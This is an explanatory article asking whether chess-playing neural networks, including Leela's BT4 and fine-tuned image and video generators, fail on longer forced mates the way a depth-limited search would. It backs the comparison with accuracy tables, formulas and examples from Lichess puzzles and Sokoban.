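# Do neural networks fail with depth the way a depth-limited search does? Evidence from chess puzzles and Sokoban

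## The question and the terms it needs

Chess programs have traditionally chosen their moves by search. They play through possible continuations, score the final positions, and pick the move with the best result they can force. More recently, researchers have also trained neural networks to pick a move from the current board without playing through continuations, and some of these networks play very strong chess. It is hard to tell from a network's weights what it computes to choose a move. One indirect approach is to give the network problems whose solutions lie at different distances ahead, record where it fails, and compare those failures with those of a search that stops at a fixed distance.

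In one puzzle from the database of Lichess, a free chess website, it is White's turn to move. The AI platform Hugging Face hosts a copy of the database. White has a king on g1, a rook on d1, a knight on f3 and five pawns. Black has a king on g8 behind unmoved pawns on f7, g7 and h7, a rook on a6, a knight on c5, two more pawns, and a second rook that has just captured a white rook on e5. White's best move is to play the rook from d1 to d8, giving check. This is better than the obvious move, recapturing with the knight, which only levels the material. After the check, Black's king has nowhere to go, so Black's only legal reply is to block by moving the rook from e5 to e8, and White's rook captures it with checkmate. Chess players call this a mate in two, because White needs two moves.

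Two solvers can attempt this position. One is a program that tries every legal move for White, every reply to each, and every White move after that. It finds the mate because the mate is in one of the lines it tries. The other is a neural network. It takes the board as numbers, passes them once through a fixed stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each of White's 28 legal moves. Its choice is the most probable move. If both solvers choose the rook check, their answers to this puzzle don't distinguish them. The question is whether they fail on the same kind of problem. When the solution is one full move longer, the program's search stops before the mate, and it has to choose a move by rules of thumb. It is far from obvious that the network's accuracy should drop at the same solution length, or at any particular length.

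### How a search picks a move

A ply is one move by one player. The mate above takes three plies (White, Black, White). A mate in n takes 2n−1 plies, because the attacker makes n moves and the defender makes n−1 replies between them.

A position's game tree contains every possible continuation from it. The position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each reply branches further, until the game ends. The standard way to choose a move from this tree is minimax, which Lai (2015) describes in *Giraffe*, a thesis on a chess engine that learned by playing against itself. Minimax scores a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, then works backwards from the ends of the tree, choosing for each side in turn the branch that is worst for its opponent. It assumes that the opponent never errs. The path that results when both sides choose this way is the principal variation. In a puzzle, the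 recorded solution serves as the principal variation.

The chess game tree is too large to search completely with minimax. Lai estimates that it has roughly 10<sup>123</sup> positions, assuming about 35 legal moves per position and games of about 80 plies. Programs therefore use a depth-limited search, which stops after a set number of plies and uses an evaluation function to score the positions it has reached by then, without looking further. The simplest evaluation function adds up the values of the pieces, counting nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, and one for a pawn.

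In the puzzle, a program that counts pieces and searches one ply deep takes back with the knight, since that recovers five points and no other move recovers anything. At two plies it makes the same choice, because White is still a rook down after Black blocks the rook check. At three plies the search reaches the checkmate, which outscores everything else, so the program chooses the rook check. The extra ply alone changes the choice, without any learning.

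Alpha-beta pruning is a refinement of minimax that skips any branch that provably cannot change the choice at the root. In the best case, according to Lai, it lets a program search about twice as deep in the same time. At a given depth, it returns the same move as plain minimax, so it makes the same mistakes.

Quiescence search changes the mistakes a depth-limited search makes. A search that stops right after a queen captures a pawn counts the pawn as a gain, even if another pawn is about to take the queen. This is the horizon effect, and extra depth does not remove it, because there is always a last ply. Engines deal with it by following captures (and, in some engines, checks or promotions) past the nominal limit until the position settles. In the example, White's mating move is a capture, so a program with a nominal depth of two plies and a quiescence search would examine it anyway, and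 could solve a three-ply problem "at depth two". Real engines also abandon unpromising lines early. For both reasons, an engine's depth setting is only a rough guide to how far its lines reach.

Stockfish is the best-known alpha-beta engine. Its current versions score positions with a small, fast neural network instead of hand-written rules. Researchers studying this question use Stockfish to generate training labels for networks, verify puzzles, and measure how deep a problem is.

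Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one position at a time. In each round, the search starts at the root and follows moves that have scored well or that a neural network rates as promising. It adds a new position at the end of that path, uses the network to evaluate it, and updates the scores along the path with the result. The search is limited by the number of rounds or positions. It follows some lines a long way and barely starts others, so it has no single depth at which it stops.

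### How a network picks a move without one

Leela's network produces two kinds of output, either of which can be used alone to choose a move. A policy network maps a position to a probability for each legal move, and a value network maps it to an estimate of the game's outcome. Chess programs first used policy networks to guide search. Lai trained one to estimate each move's chance of being the best, and used the estimates to decide which branches to search more. Without search, a policy network can still play by choosing the move it gives the highest probability. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes Leela's networks as grandmaster-level players even without search.

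*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to get a chess move from a network. A policy network, trained to copy Stockfish's best move, outputs a move directly. An action-value network estimates the winning chances after a given move in a given position, so the player runs it on every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. A state-value network scores only positions, so the player scores the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent.

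All three count as searchless play, which means choosing moves from network outputs on the current position or its immediate successors, with no deeper tree. The label is slightly inaccurate for the state-value player, because trying every legal move and scoring the results is a depth-limited search of one ply with a learned evaluation function. Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks on Stockfish's estimates, each produced by a 50-millisecond search, so the network learned to reproduce values that already reflected consequences many plies away. A player that searches only one ply can therefore still be right about much deeper problems.

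The same holds for more unusual designs. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image generator on pictures of chess puzzles until it marked the moving piece's square in blue and its destination in red. The generator is not given the rules or a list of legal moves, and it does not try out continuations before marking the squares.

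### What "like a search of depth d" claims

The claim "this network acts like a three-ply search" is attractive because it replaces hundreds of millions of learned numbers with a procedure that fits on half a page, and because it can be tested. A three-ply search that tries every move finds every mate in two, however odd the first move looks. On problems that need more than three plies, its accuracy falls to its guess rate, the accuracy it gets from rules of thumb or luck. If the claim is true of a network, the network's errors should fall on the same kinds of problems.

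There is some reason to expect a limit of this sort, because a network has a fixed number of layers (16 in the largest model of Ruoss and colleagues) and so does the same amount of computation per move, however hard the position is. But it need not use those layers to work through a position one ply at a time. The puzzle with the two rooks is a back-rank mate, a pattern club players know, and Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* lists 209,848 puzzles of that type. A network trained on enough of them may recognise the whole three-ply pattern at once, in which case its success on the puzzle is weak evidence of how many plies ahead it can calculate.

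An overall score cannot settle the matter. Imagine 100 puzzles, of which 60 need at most three plies and 40 need more, and two solvers with these invented results:

| | Solved of the 60 shallow puzzles | Solved of the 40 deep puzzles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-ply search | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Network | 42 | 28 | 70 |

The totals agree exactly, but the search solves every puzzle up to its depth limit and does poorly beyond it, while the network solves 70% in both columns. Matching totals would therefore assign the network a depth of three plies, which would be wrong about where it fails. The network misses 18 puzzles that a three-ply search cannot miss, and it solves far more of the deep ones. A playing-strength rating has the same weakness because it also combines many kinds of success and failure into one number.

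The natural fix is to plot accuracy against required depth, which is how far ahead a solver must look to choose the right first move. This gives an accuracy curve, and the two solvers above have very different ones. But two solvers could have matching curves even if their errors were largely unrelated. For example, each could solve 10 of the 40 deep puzzles with only two or three in common, about as many as expected by chance. Showing that a network fails on the *same puzzles* as a search requires comparing them puzzle by puzzle.

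The definition of solving also matters. First-move accuracy counts a puzzle as solved if the player finds the first move of the solution, while whole-line accuracy, which Ruoss and colleagues use, requires every move the solver has to make. A player has four chances to make a mistake in a four-move solution, so whole-line accuracy tends to fall on longer puzzles even if the player's judgement is equally good at every move.

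### Four rulers for required depth

The horizontal axis of an accuracy curve is required depth, which nobody can determine just by looking at a position. Researchers have used four rules to measure it, but these capture different things.

The cleanest measure of depth is the length of the forced mate. A search that relies on finding the checkmate itself has to reach 2n−1 plies for a mate in n, whatever its evaluation function. But this length is the distance to a proof, and a player can find the first move without the proof, for example because it is the only check on the board. The measure also applies only to mate puzzles, which make up less than a third of Lichess's roughly 6.35 million puzzles. Lichess sorts them from mate in one (912,293 puzzles) to mate in five or more (6,387).

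For the rest, the puzzle's length and rating usually stand in for depth. Lichess counts length in the solver's moves, from one to "four moves or more". This is the length of the recorded solution, which may continue past the point where the gain is plain. Lichess built the database by using Stockfish to re-examine interesting positions from 600 million analysed games, and it rates each puzzle by treating every attempt as a rated game between the player and the puzzle. A high rating therefore means that people often fail, for whatever reason. The database copy on Hugging Face includes a mate in one rated 1,662 and a mate in three rated 1,230. People find the mate in one harder, even though its distance to mate is one ply and the other puzzle's is five.

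Razlighi and colleagues write that rating and length "only approximate" the lookahead a puzzle needs, so they use an engine instead. They run Stockfish 19 at increasing depths and record the shallowest depth at which its best move is the puzzle's answer. This first-solving depth applies to every kind of puzzle and is unaffected by human weaknesses, but it depends on the engine as well as the puzzle. They point out that Stockfish at depth 1 still follows captures until the position is quiet, then scores that position with a network that learned from deeper searches. So a first-solving depth of 1 does not mean that one ply of plain lookahead is enough. An engine can also choose the right move at depth 2 for a bad reason, drop it at depth 3 and return to it at depth 9, and the puzzle's first-solving depth would still be 2.

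Sokoban, the other game in which researchers have studied this question, needs its own measure of depth. It is a single-player puzzle in which the player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked squares, but can't pull them. There are no opponent's replies to consider, and difficulty is usually measured by the number of steps in a solution. That number only loosely reflects how far ahead the player must look. Walking down a long empty corridor can add a dozen steps without requiring a decision, while one push into a corner can strand a box permanently and make the level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves.

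## The accuracy curve a depth-limited search produces

For forced mates, anyone can work out the accuracy curve of a depth-limited search on paper. Take a full-width search, one that tries every legal move at every ply, and stop it after D plies. Let g be its guess rate and A(n) the share of mates in n for which it plays the right first move. A mate in n takes 2n − 1 plies, so:

- A(n) = 1 when 2n − 1 ≤ D
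- A(n) = g when 2n − 1 > D

With D = 3 and g = 0.30, the program solves every mate in one and mate in two, and 30% of longer mates. Its accuracy curve is a step that drops between mates in two and mates in three.

The 0.30 guess rate is invented, but a rate well above zero is realistic. Picking legal moves at random solves 5.5% of the 10,000 test puzzles that Razlighi and colleagues used, and a program that favours checks and captures should do better. The guess rate may also vary with the length of the mate, which would tilt the lower part of the curve a little.

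The drop can occur one ply away from where the formula puts it, depending on when the search tests for checkmate. Lai's thesis gives two versions of depth-limited minimax. One tests for checkmate before it tests the depth limit, so it detects a mate on the last ply it reaches. The other calls the evaluation function as soon as it reaches the depth limit. If that function only counts pieces, it gives checkmate no special score, and the search has to go one ply deeper to find that the loser has no legal move. The condition for this version is 2n ≤ D, so at D = 3 it reliably solves only mates in one.

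The formula also assumes that the program chooses the quickest mate available. If every win scores 1, a seven-ply search that finds a mate in two and a different mate in four scores them equally and may choose the slower one, which may count as a mistake under the answer key. Engines avoid this by giving faster mates higher scores.

Taken literally, the step is refuted by a single missed mate in two, since a full-width three-ply search would find every one. Nobody expects a neural network to be that exact, so a fairer version of the claim allows for some errors. A network that imitates the three-ply search but randomly loses 10% of its correct answers would score 90, 90, 27, 27 and 27% on mates in one to five. Its accuracy is lower at every depth, but the drop still falls between mates in two and mates in three.

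### Depth that varies between positions

Few programs stop at the same ply everywhere. With a time limit, for instance, a search gets further when each side has only a few legal moves. Lai's engine Giraffe replaces the depth limit with a probability threshold, which has the same effect. In the simplest version, it divides a probability of 1 equally among the moves at the root, divides each share equally among the replies, and stops following a line once the line's share falls below, say, 0.0000001. With 35 legal moves at every turn, it stops at the fifth ply. If the attacker has 35 moves but the defender is always in check with two replies, it stops at the seventh.

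For a solver like this, D differs from puzzle to puzzle, and the step becomes a blurred step:

A(n) = P(D ≥ 2n − 1) + P(D < 2n − 1)·g

Suppose the search reaches one ply on 10% of puzzles, three on 20%, five on 40%, seven on 20% and nine on 10%. A mate in three needs five plies, so the solver finds it by search on 70% of puzzles and guesses on the other 30%. With 30% of those guesses correct, its total accuracy is 79%. Accuracy still falls fastest just past the typical depth of five plies, but the decline is gradual. Strictly, each puzzle length needs its own set of probabilities, because this kind of search goes deeper than usual in attacks full of checks.

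### Searches that skip moves

A selective search discards moves that look poor, so it can fail even a short puzzle by discarding the answer. Suppose that it goes deep enough for every mate in the test and considers every defence. At each of the attacker's n turns it keeps the mating move with probability p, independently of the other turns. It then finds the whole mate with probability p<sup>n</sup> and otherwise guesses:

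A(n) ≈ p<sup>n</sup> + (1 − p<sup>n</sup>)·g

The table gives the percentage of first moves each solver finds, with g = 0.30 throughout and p = 0.95 for the selective searches.

| Solver | Mate in 1 | Mate in 2 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 4 | Mate in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width, three plies | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Full-width, one to nine plies | 100 | 93 | 79 | 51 | 37 |
| Selective, one defence per turn | 96.5 | 93.2 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 84.2 |
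| Selective, two defences per turn | 96.5 | 90.0 | 78.9 | 62.4 | 44.3 |

The last row corrects a simplification by counting moves against every defence, since the search needs a mating move against each one to prove a mate. If the defender has two replies at each turn, a mate in three contains 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 attacking decisions instead of three, and the exponent in the formula becomes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1. Accuracy then falls by more than half between mates in one and mates in five, even though the program has no depth limit.

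The blurred-step formula becomes the selective formula when P(D ≥ 2n − 1) = p<sup>n</sup>. A selective search with p = 0.95 therefore has exactly the same accuracy curve as a full-width search that reaches one ply on 95% of puzzles, three plies on 90.25%, and so on. More generally, if a curve A(n) never rises with n and never falls below g, a spread of depths with P(D ≥ 2n − 1) = (A(n) − g)/(1 − g) reproduces it.

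A smooth decline therefore rules out a full-width search to one fixed depth, but other kinds of search could still produce it. Pattern recognition without search could too, because long mates are far rarer than short ones in the Lichess database. A network that only recognised patterns would have seen fewer of them in training and would probably do worse on them. To tell these explanations apart, we have to look at individual failures. A search that runs out of time should fail in positions with many legal moves, and a selective search should fail when the winning move looks bad.

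### What whole-line scoring does to the curve

The discussion so far assumes that accuracy is measured on the first move. Scoring the whole line can make a player seem to have trouble with depth when it doesn't. If a player finds the right move with probability q at every turn, no matter how far away the mate is, its first-move accuracy is flat, but its whole-line accuracy for a mate in n is q<sup>n</sup>. With q = 0.90, whole-line accuracy is 90, 81, 72.9, 65.6 and 59.0% for mates in one to five.

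Whole-line scoring also distorts the step. In a mate in five, the three-ply search has to guess its first three moves before the mate is within reach. Its whole-line accuracies for mates in one to five are 100, 100, 30, 9 and 2.7%, so the flat lower part of the step becomes a steep slope.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports both kinds of score for one network. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on nearly the same data as Ruoss and colleagues and tested it on 1,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles. The network's move matched Stockfish's first choice on 70.5% of the puzzles, but it completed the whole solution, which averaged 3.69 moves, on only 58.8%. The two scores use different answer keys (Stockfish at depth 20 for one, the recorded solution for the other), so the gap between them is only a rough measure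 of how much whole-line scoring lowers the score. An independent 70.5% chance at each move would give 49.7% on two-move solutions and 35.0% on three-move ones. The later moves of a combination may well be easier than the first, in which case the per-move chance q is not constant.

### Why an engine's depth setting misleads

A real engine set to depth 3 does not produce the step, and quiescence search is only one reason. Engines also commonly search forced situations, such as checks and recaptures, more deeply, as *Variable Depth Search* describes. Lai notes that extending the search after a check, or where there is only one legal reply, makes engines stronger. Mate puzzles consist of such forced lines, so an engine can solve a longer mate than its depth setting suggests.

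Reductions work the other way. An engine sorts the moves in each position by how promising they look and searches those late in the list to less than the nominal depth. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave Stockfish 14 a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, an endgame study in which White has a forced mate in 15, or 29 plies. Stockfish found the mate only at a nominal depth of 37, after 24 minutes. The likely cause is White's third move, a bishop check that gives up a knight. Other moves leave White with more material, so the engine probably places the check near the end of the list and searches what follows it less deeply.

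Stockfish's evaluation function makes depth even harder to interpret, because its network, which Maharaj and colleagues call a depth multiplier, learned from deeper searches.

Searching some moves deeper than others can also cause errors. Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, found that in winning positions an engine's score tends to rise as it searches deeper. A move therefore gains an unfair advantage if the engine searches it to a greater depth than the alternatives. In a position from the 1954 world championship match, the engine Crafty scores a pawn push above a knight move at every depth from 7 to 17. But the knight move scores 2.84 at depth 12 and the pawn push scores 2.77 at depth 7, so an engine that compared those scores would pick the weaker move.

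Because of reductions, the depth at which an engine finds a move depends partly on how bad the move looks at first. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses this effect to reward a puzzle generator for counter-intuitive positions. The main term in its score is very close to the depth at which an engine first solves a puzzle, which others treat as a measure of the depth the puzzle requires.

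### What researchers have measured

The obvious control is to run Stockfish at a series of fixed depths and plot its accuracy on mates of each length, but a published curve of that kind is hard to find. *Diversifying AI* (2023) reports that Stockfish 15 solves more than 99% of a set of Lichess puzzles, but it limits the engine to 20 minutes a move rather than to a fixed depth, so the result doesn't show its accuracy at a given depth. The closest substitute is from Razlighi and colleagues, who found that Stockfish 19 plays the answer to 7,748 of their 10,000 puzzles at nominal depth 1, though depth 1 in a modern engine involves far more than one ply of plain lookahead.

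*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compares Stockfish at different depths by how often it plays the move a human played. Stockfish matches humans more often at depth 1 than at depth 5, but less often than at depth 15. Human moves are not necessarily correct, but the result is a reason not to assume that agreement with an outside answer key must rise steadily with depth.

There is much more data on how often an engine's chosen move changes with depth. In "go-deep" experiments, researchers search a position to one ply, then two, then three, and count how often the best move differs from the previous depth's. They wanted to measure the value of extra depth, since earlier work had suggested that the playing strength a program gains from one more ply correlates with how often that ply changes its move.

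Heinz (1998) found that his program DarkThought still changed its move in about 16% of searches at depths of 11 to 14 plies, with no conclusive sign of a decline beyond that. The test set had 343 positions (Heinz 1999, *Experimental Results*). In a subset of 130, the change rate fell from 38.5% at depth 2 to 13.1%, or just 17 positions, at depth 14 (*Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*). A real downward trend could easily go undetected with numbers this small.

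Guid and Bratko (2007) repeated the experiment on more than 40,000 positions, and there the decline is plain. Guid's thesis gives the updated figures:

| Engine and positions | Changes at depth 3 | Changes at depth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty, roughly balanced | 36.0% | 23.2% |
| Crafty, winning | 37.4% | 17.9% |
| Rybka, roughly balanced | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Rybka, winning | 22.4% | 12.2% |

Rybka was the stronger engine by more than 300 rating points, and Guid attributes its steadier choices to a better evaluation function. In 2005 Steenhuisen ran Crafty to a depth of 20 plies and, by Guid's account, found that the chance of a new best move falls exponentially with depth. Schröder (2002), in *The law of diminishing returns*, reports that his own engine, Rebel, changed its best move far less often, below 2% of the time from 16 plies on. His figures come from a running log instead of a fixed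 test set, and the positions in which an engine gets that deep may be the easy ones.

A change of move is not always a correction. At depth 12, in the roughly balanced positions, a third of Crafty's changes went back to the move it had preferred two plies earlier. The change rate does limit how much accuracy can rise. If the move changes in 23% of positions at a given ply, accuracy over the whole set cannot rise by more than 23 points at that ply. The step requires a rise of 70 points at a single ply. These figures are compatible because the step describes puzzles that all have the same required depth, while positions from real games have many different required depths. Averaging over these positions would hide the step even if the search were perfectly rigid.

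### The horizon effect as a fingerprint

An accuracy curve counts mistakes but doesn't show what kind they are. A depth-limited search makes a characteristic kind of mistake called the horizon effect, which Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, described in the 1970s. A queen capturing a defended pawn is one example. In a more damaging form, the program gives up material to delay a larger loss until it falls beyond the search depth.

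Suppose White's bishop is trapped, Black can take it next turn whatever White does, and White's program searches two plies. If White makes a quiet move, the search ends with the bishop gone, a loss of three points. If White instead pushes a pawn to attack Black's queen, Black spends the turn taking the pawn, and the search ends with the bishop still on the board and only one point lost, so the program gives up the pawn. The bishop is still trapped on the next turn, and if the program has another pawn to offer, it offers that too. Quiescence search does not help here, because when the search stops it is White's move, White has no need to capture anything, and the position looks calm.

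Such delays also affect measured depth. When a defender blocks a check with a piece that the attacker simply takes, the mate becomes two plies longer but no harder to understand. The back-rank puzzle from the previous section is a mate in two only because Black can put a rook in the way.

If a network worked like a search with a fixed limit, it should make these delaying sacrifices when a loss is about to come within its range, but not when the loss is a little closer or further away. That pattern would be much more specific evidence than a sloping accuracy curve.

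### A forced mate that Leela missed

Monte Carlo tree search has a different weakness. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) discusses traps, positions where a wrong move gives the opponent a fairly short forced win. Traps are common even in grandmaster games, and a systematic minimax search finds them once it is deep enough. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews evidence that a standard form of Monte Carlo search tends to misjudge such positions even when the refutation is short. This search divides its effort among moves according to their average results, and one winning reply among many harmless ones barely changes the average at first.

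Maharaj and colleagues also gave the corrected Plaskett's Puzzle to Leela Chess Zero, which had not found the mate after searching 60 million positions. The winning first move is a knight check on f6, but Leela had devoted 7.4% of its search to that move and 92.5% to a knight capture on e3.

The rule Leela uses to divide its search effort explains part of this. In each round, the search follows the move with the highest sum of two terms. The first is the average evaluation of the positions already examined after that move. The second is a bonus that grows with the policy network's probability for the move and shrinks as the search spends more rounds on it. The policy network gave the capture 15.8% and the check 7.4%. If their average evaluations had stayed equal, the effort would have split about two to one. The actual split was more than twelve to one, so the evaluations must have shifted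 much more of the effort toward the capture. White gives up material early in the mating line, and the network's evaluations showed no compensation for it until the search reached the mate.

Leela came closer to finding the mate than its failure suggests. Going by the percentages, about 4.4 million of the positions it searched followed the knight check. When Maharaj and colleagues played the check for Leela, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, compared with around 500 million for Stockfish from the same point. Leela could therefore find a mate that far away, and a depth limit is a poor description of its failure, which came from how it chose where to search.

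This result comes from one puzzle and one network from 2021, and Maharaj and colleagues expected more training to improve it. Their paper also does not explain why its list of Leela's five best moves omits the capture that took nearly all the search effort. Later Leela networks may give the knight check a higher probability from the start, and the same search would then find the mate sooner.

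## Networks on forced mates of increasing length

Lin and colleagues tested BT4, one of Leela's policy networks, on forced mates without letting it search. BT4 is a transformer with 15 layers, and in each layer any square can take in information from any other. Each step in Leela's older convolutional networks combined only neighbouring squares, so information about a piece on h8 needed at least seven steps to reach a1. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), BT4's policy alone is nearly 300 points stronger on Elo, the usual scale of playing strength, than the project's best convolutional network.

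The test used 20,000 Lichess puzzles for each length from mate in one to mate in four, and 5,000 for the rarer mates in five. BT4 solved 99.6% of the mates in one, 97.0% of those in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. The margin of error is about 0.6 points at mate in four and 1.3 points at mate in five, too small to explain the decline. The paper also gives an unexplained overall accuracy of 93.2%, whereas the average over all 85,000 puzzles would be 89.6%.

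Lin and colleagues do not state whether they scored the first move or the whole line. In similar tests, Ruoss and colleagues scored the whole line, as did Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, who studied an older Leela network and also accepted any line that ended in checkmate. Either way, BT4 finds the first move of at least about 70% of mates in five, where the checkmate is nine plies away, because a player that completes a solution has normally found its first move.

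### Fitting the search curves to BT4

The table compares BT4 with four curves calculated from the formulas for searches and for whole-line scoring. Lin and colleagues published only the first row, which shows BT4's results. The settings for the other rows were chosen so that the curves come close to those results.

| Solver | Scoring | Mate in 1 | Mate in 2 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 4 | Mate in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
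| BT4, measured | Not stated | 99.6 | 97.0 | 89.0 | 77.6 | 70.7 |
| Full-width, five plies, guess rate 74% | First move | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74 | 74 |
| Selective, two defences per turn, guess rate 30% | First move | 98.6 | 95.9 | 90.8 | 81.7 | 67.4 |
| Right on 93.3% of moves at any depth | Whole line | 93.3 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Full-width, three plies, guess rate 89% | Whole line | 100 | 100 | 89.0 | 79.2 | 70.5 |

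If the figures count first moves, a full-width search that stops short of nine plies would have to guess correctly at least about 70% of the time to match BT4 on the longest mates. A simple rule of thumb is unlikely to do that well. Razlighi and colleagues tried a rule that plays a mate if there is one, otherwise the best capture, otherwise a check, and it found 38.0% of the first moves in their 10,000 test puzzles of all kinds. Even a high guess rate would not reproduce the way BT4's accuracy declines, which is by 2.6, 8.0, 11.4 and 6.9 points from one length to the next, because a fixed-depth search has a single drop.

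A search whose depth varies between puzzles can match these figures exactly, as it can match any falling curve. With a guess rate of 30%, it would have to reach nine plies on 58% of the puzzles and fail to reach three on about 4%. At 35 legal moves per turn, a full nine-ply search has about 54 million final positions even with perfect alpha-beta pruning. Forced replies make the tree much smaller in mate puzzles, but a network that searched nine plies in 15 layers would almost certainly have to skip most moves.

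A selective search is therefore the more natural comparison. The selective search in the table keeps the mating move with 98% probability at each decision, and its curve stays within about four points of BT4's at every length. But the remaining gaps are too large to be due to chance, and a network that recognised short mating patterns more reliably than long ones could have the same slope.

If the figures count whole solutions, BT4's average success rate per move is the nth root of its accuracy on mates in n. That rate is 99.6% for mates in one, 98.5% for mates in two, 96.2% for mates in three, 93.9% for mates in four and 93.3% for mates in five. A player with a constant error rate would have the same success rate per move at every length. At 93.3% per move, such a player would match BT4 on mates in five but score ten percentage points lower on mates in two.

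BT4's whole-line scores can be used to estimate how often it finds the first move at each length. Once the attacker has found the first move of a mate in four and the defender has replied, the position is a mate in three. Dividing BT4's accuracy at each length by its accuracy on mates one move shorter therefore gives the estimate. It is 97.4% for mates in two, 91.8% for mates in three, 87.2% for mates in four and 91.1% for mates in five. The estimates don't decline steadily from mate in three onwards, which on this reading is why a three-ply search with a guess rate of 89% fits so well.

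The fit does not show that BT4 contains a three-ply search. It works only because the solver picks the right move 89% of the time when the mate is beyond its search depth, and it does not explain that ability. Whatever provides the ability could probably find the short mates too.

The estimates also assume that the rest of a long mate is as hard as an ordinary shorter one. But a player that finds one move of a puzzle tends to find the others. Razlighi and colleagues' image generator solved 38.3% of whole puzzles, and would have solved 33.1% if its success on each move were independent of the others. If BT4 is similar, its real first-move rates are somewhat lower than these estimates.

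Mates in one are a simpler test of whether BT4 runs an exact search, because a one-ply search would find every one. BT4 missed 0.4% of them, or about 80 puzzles. A few of those may have had a second checkmate that the answer key left out, but BT4 does make real errors at this length. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White's queen can capture on h7 with checkmate. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture with check. Removing White's pawn from g2, which plays no part in the mate, raises the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%.

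### Changing the curve without adding layers

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested the same release of BT4 and found that it solved 77% of mates in four, in line with the earlier result. They then trained it further through self-play without search. The training favoured moves that improved the winning chances and penalised the network for dropping moves that the original BT4 had rated highly.

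After about two thousand training steps, the network solved 81% of the mates in four. It had no more layers than before, so a shortage of layers cannot explain the failures that training fixed. The network also does not seem to have learned to look further ahead. In 71% of the original network's failures, the solution was already its second choice. Training mostly moved such solutions up to first choice, and it fixed no failure in which the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5%.

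How steeply performance falls with mate length depends on the training method as well as the network's size. Miłosz and colleagues measured the probability that the network would play the entire solution if it sampled each move from its output probabilities. Self-play without the penalty raised this probability for short mates but cut it to 7% of its original value for mates in five.

Skill at finding mates is also separable from overall playing strength. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains but lost roughly 260 Elo points. BT4 originally learned from games in which all wins counted equally, so its training did little to favor the quickest mate. Some of its "failures" on mate puzzles may be moves that win more slowly.

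### Image and video generators

Razlighi and colleagues instead fine-tuned two general-purpose generators, Qwen-Image-2.1 for editing images and Wan2.2 for making short videos, each on three million Lichess puzzles. The input is a picture of the board, 256 pixels wide, and an instruction specifying the side to move. Before fine-tuning, the image generator was barely better than chance at telling the right move from other legal ones.

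The image model colours the squares of the next move. The video model goes on to draw the position after that move, the opponent's reply, and so on for up to eight plies. It draws one continuation and does not compare alternatives. Only its first move counts in the test. A model that marks an illegal move fails the puzzle.

Both models produce pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. After one step, the output is a faint blend of several candidate moves, with the more likely ones marked more strongly. Reading the strongest blue and red squares at this point, instead of finishing the picture, raises first-move accuracy from 56.0% to 62.5% for the image model and from 56.4% to 63.9% for the video model. The table uses these one-step readings.

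| | Mate in 1 | Mate in 2 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 4 or more | No mate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video model | 92.4% | 87.2% | 76.7% | 64.4% | 57.5% |
| Image model | 90.4% | 85.3% | 69.6% | 64.4% | 56.4% |
| Number of puzzles | 853 | 944 | 313 | 90 | 7,800 |

The image model missed 82 mates in one and the video model missed 65. Most of these cannot be alternative solutions marked as wrong, because Razlighi and colleagues found a second, equally good move in only about 0.2% of all starting positions. Some of the errors may come from drawing the move badly rather than choosing the wrong one. For example, 8.6% of the image model's moves were illegal when its output was read after two steps. Even so, a model that misses dozens of mates in one but finds the first move in almost two thirds of mates in four or more does not behave like a search with a fixed depth limit.

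The image model's largest drop in accuracy, 15.7 points, falls between mates in two and mates in three, where a three-ply search would also have its drop. But the model finds 87.7% of first moves in mates of up to two moves and 68.5% in longer ones, so it keeps 78% of its accuracy on mates too long for a three-ply search to find. The video model has no clear drop at any one length.

The group of longest mates has only 90 puzzles. Each model solved 58 of them, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The image model scored lower on these than on mates in three, and higher than on puzzles without a mate, but both differences could easily be chance. The percentages also aren't directly comparable with BT4's, because Razlighi and colleagues chose test puzzles from eight rating bands, from below 1000 to above 2500, so their set probably contains more hard puzzles than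 an ordinary sample.

In their results, the effect of solution length depends on the scoring rule. Across all puzzles, the video model finds the first move about equally often whether the solution takes three moves or at least four (57.4% and 57.1%), but its whole-line accuracy falls from 25.8% to 12.3%.

### Why mates suit rules of thumb

A mate in four takes seven plies. The solutions in Razlighi and colleagues' training set average 3.6 plies, counting at most eight per puzzle, so most of the puzzles without a mate are probably shorter than seven plies. Yet the models do no worse on the long mates than on the puzzles without a mate, so mates must be easier for some reason that has little to do with length.

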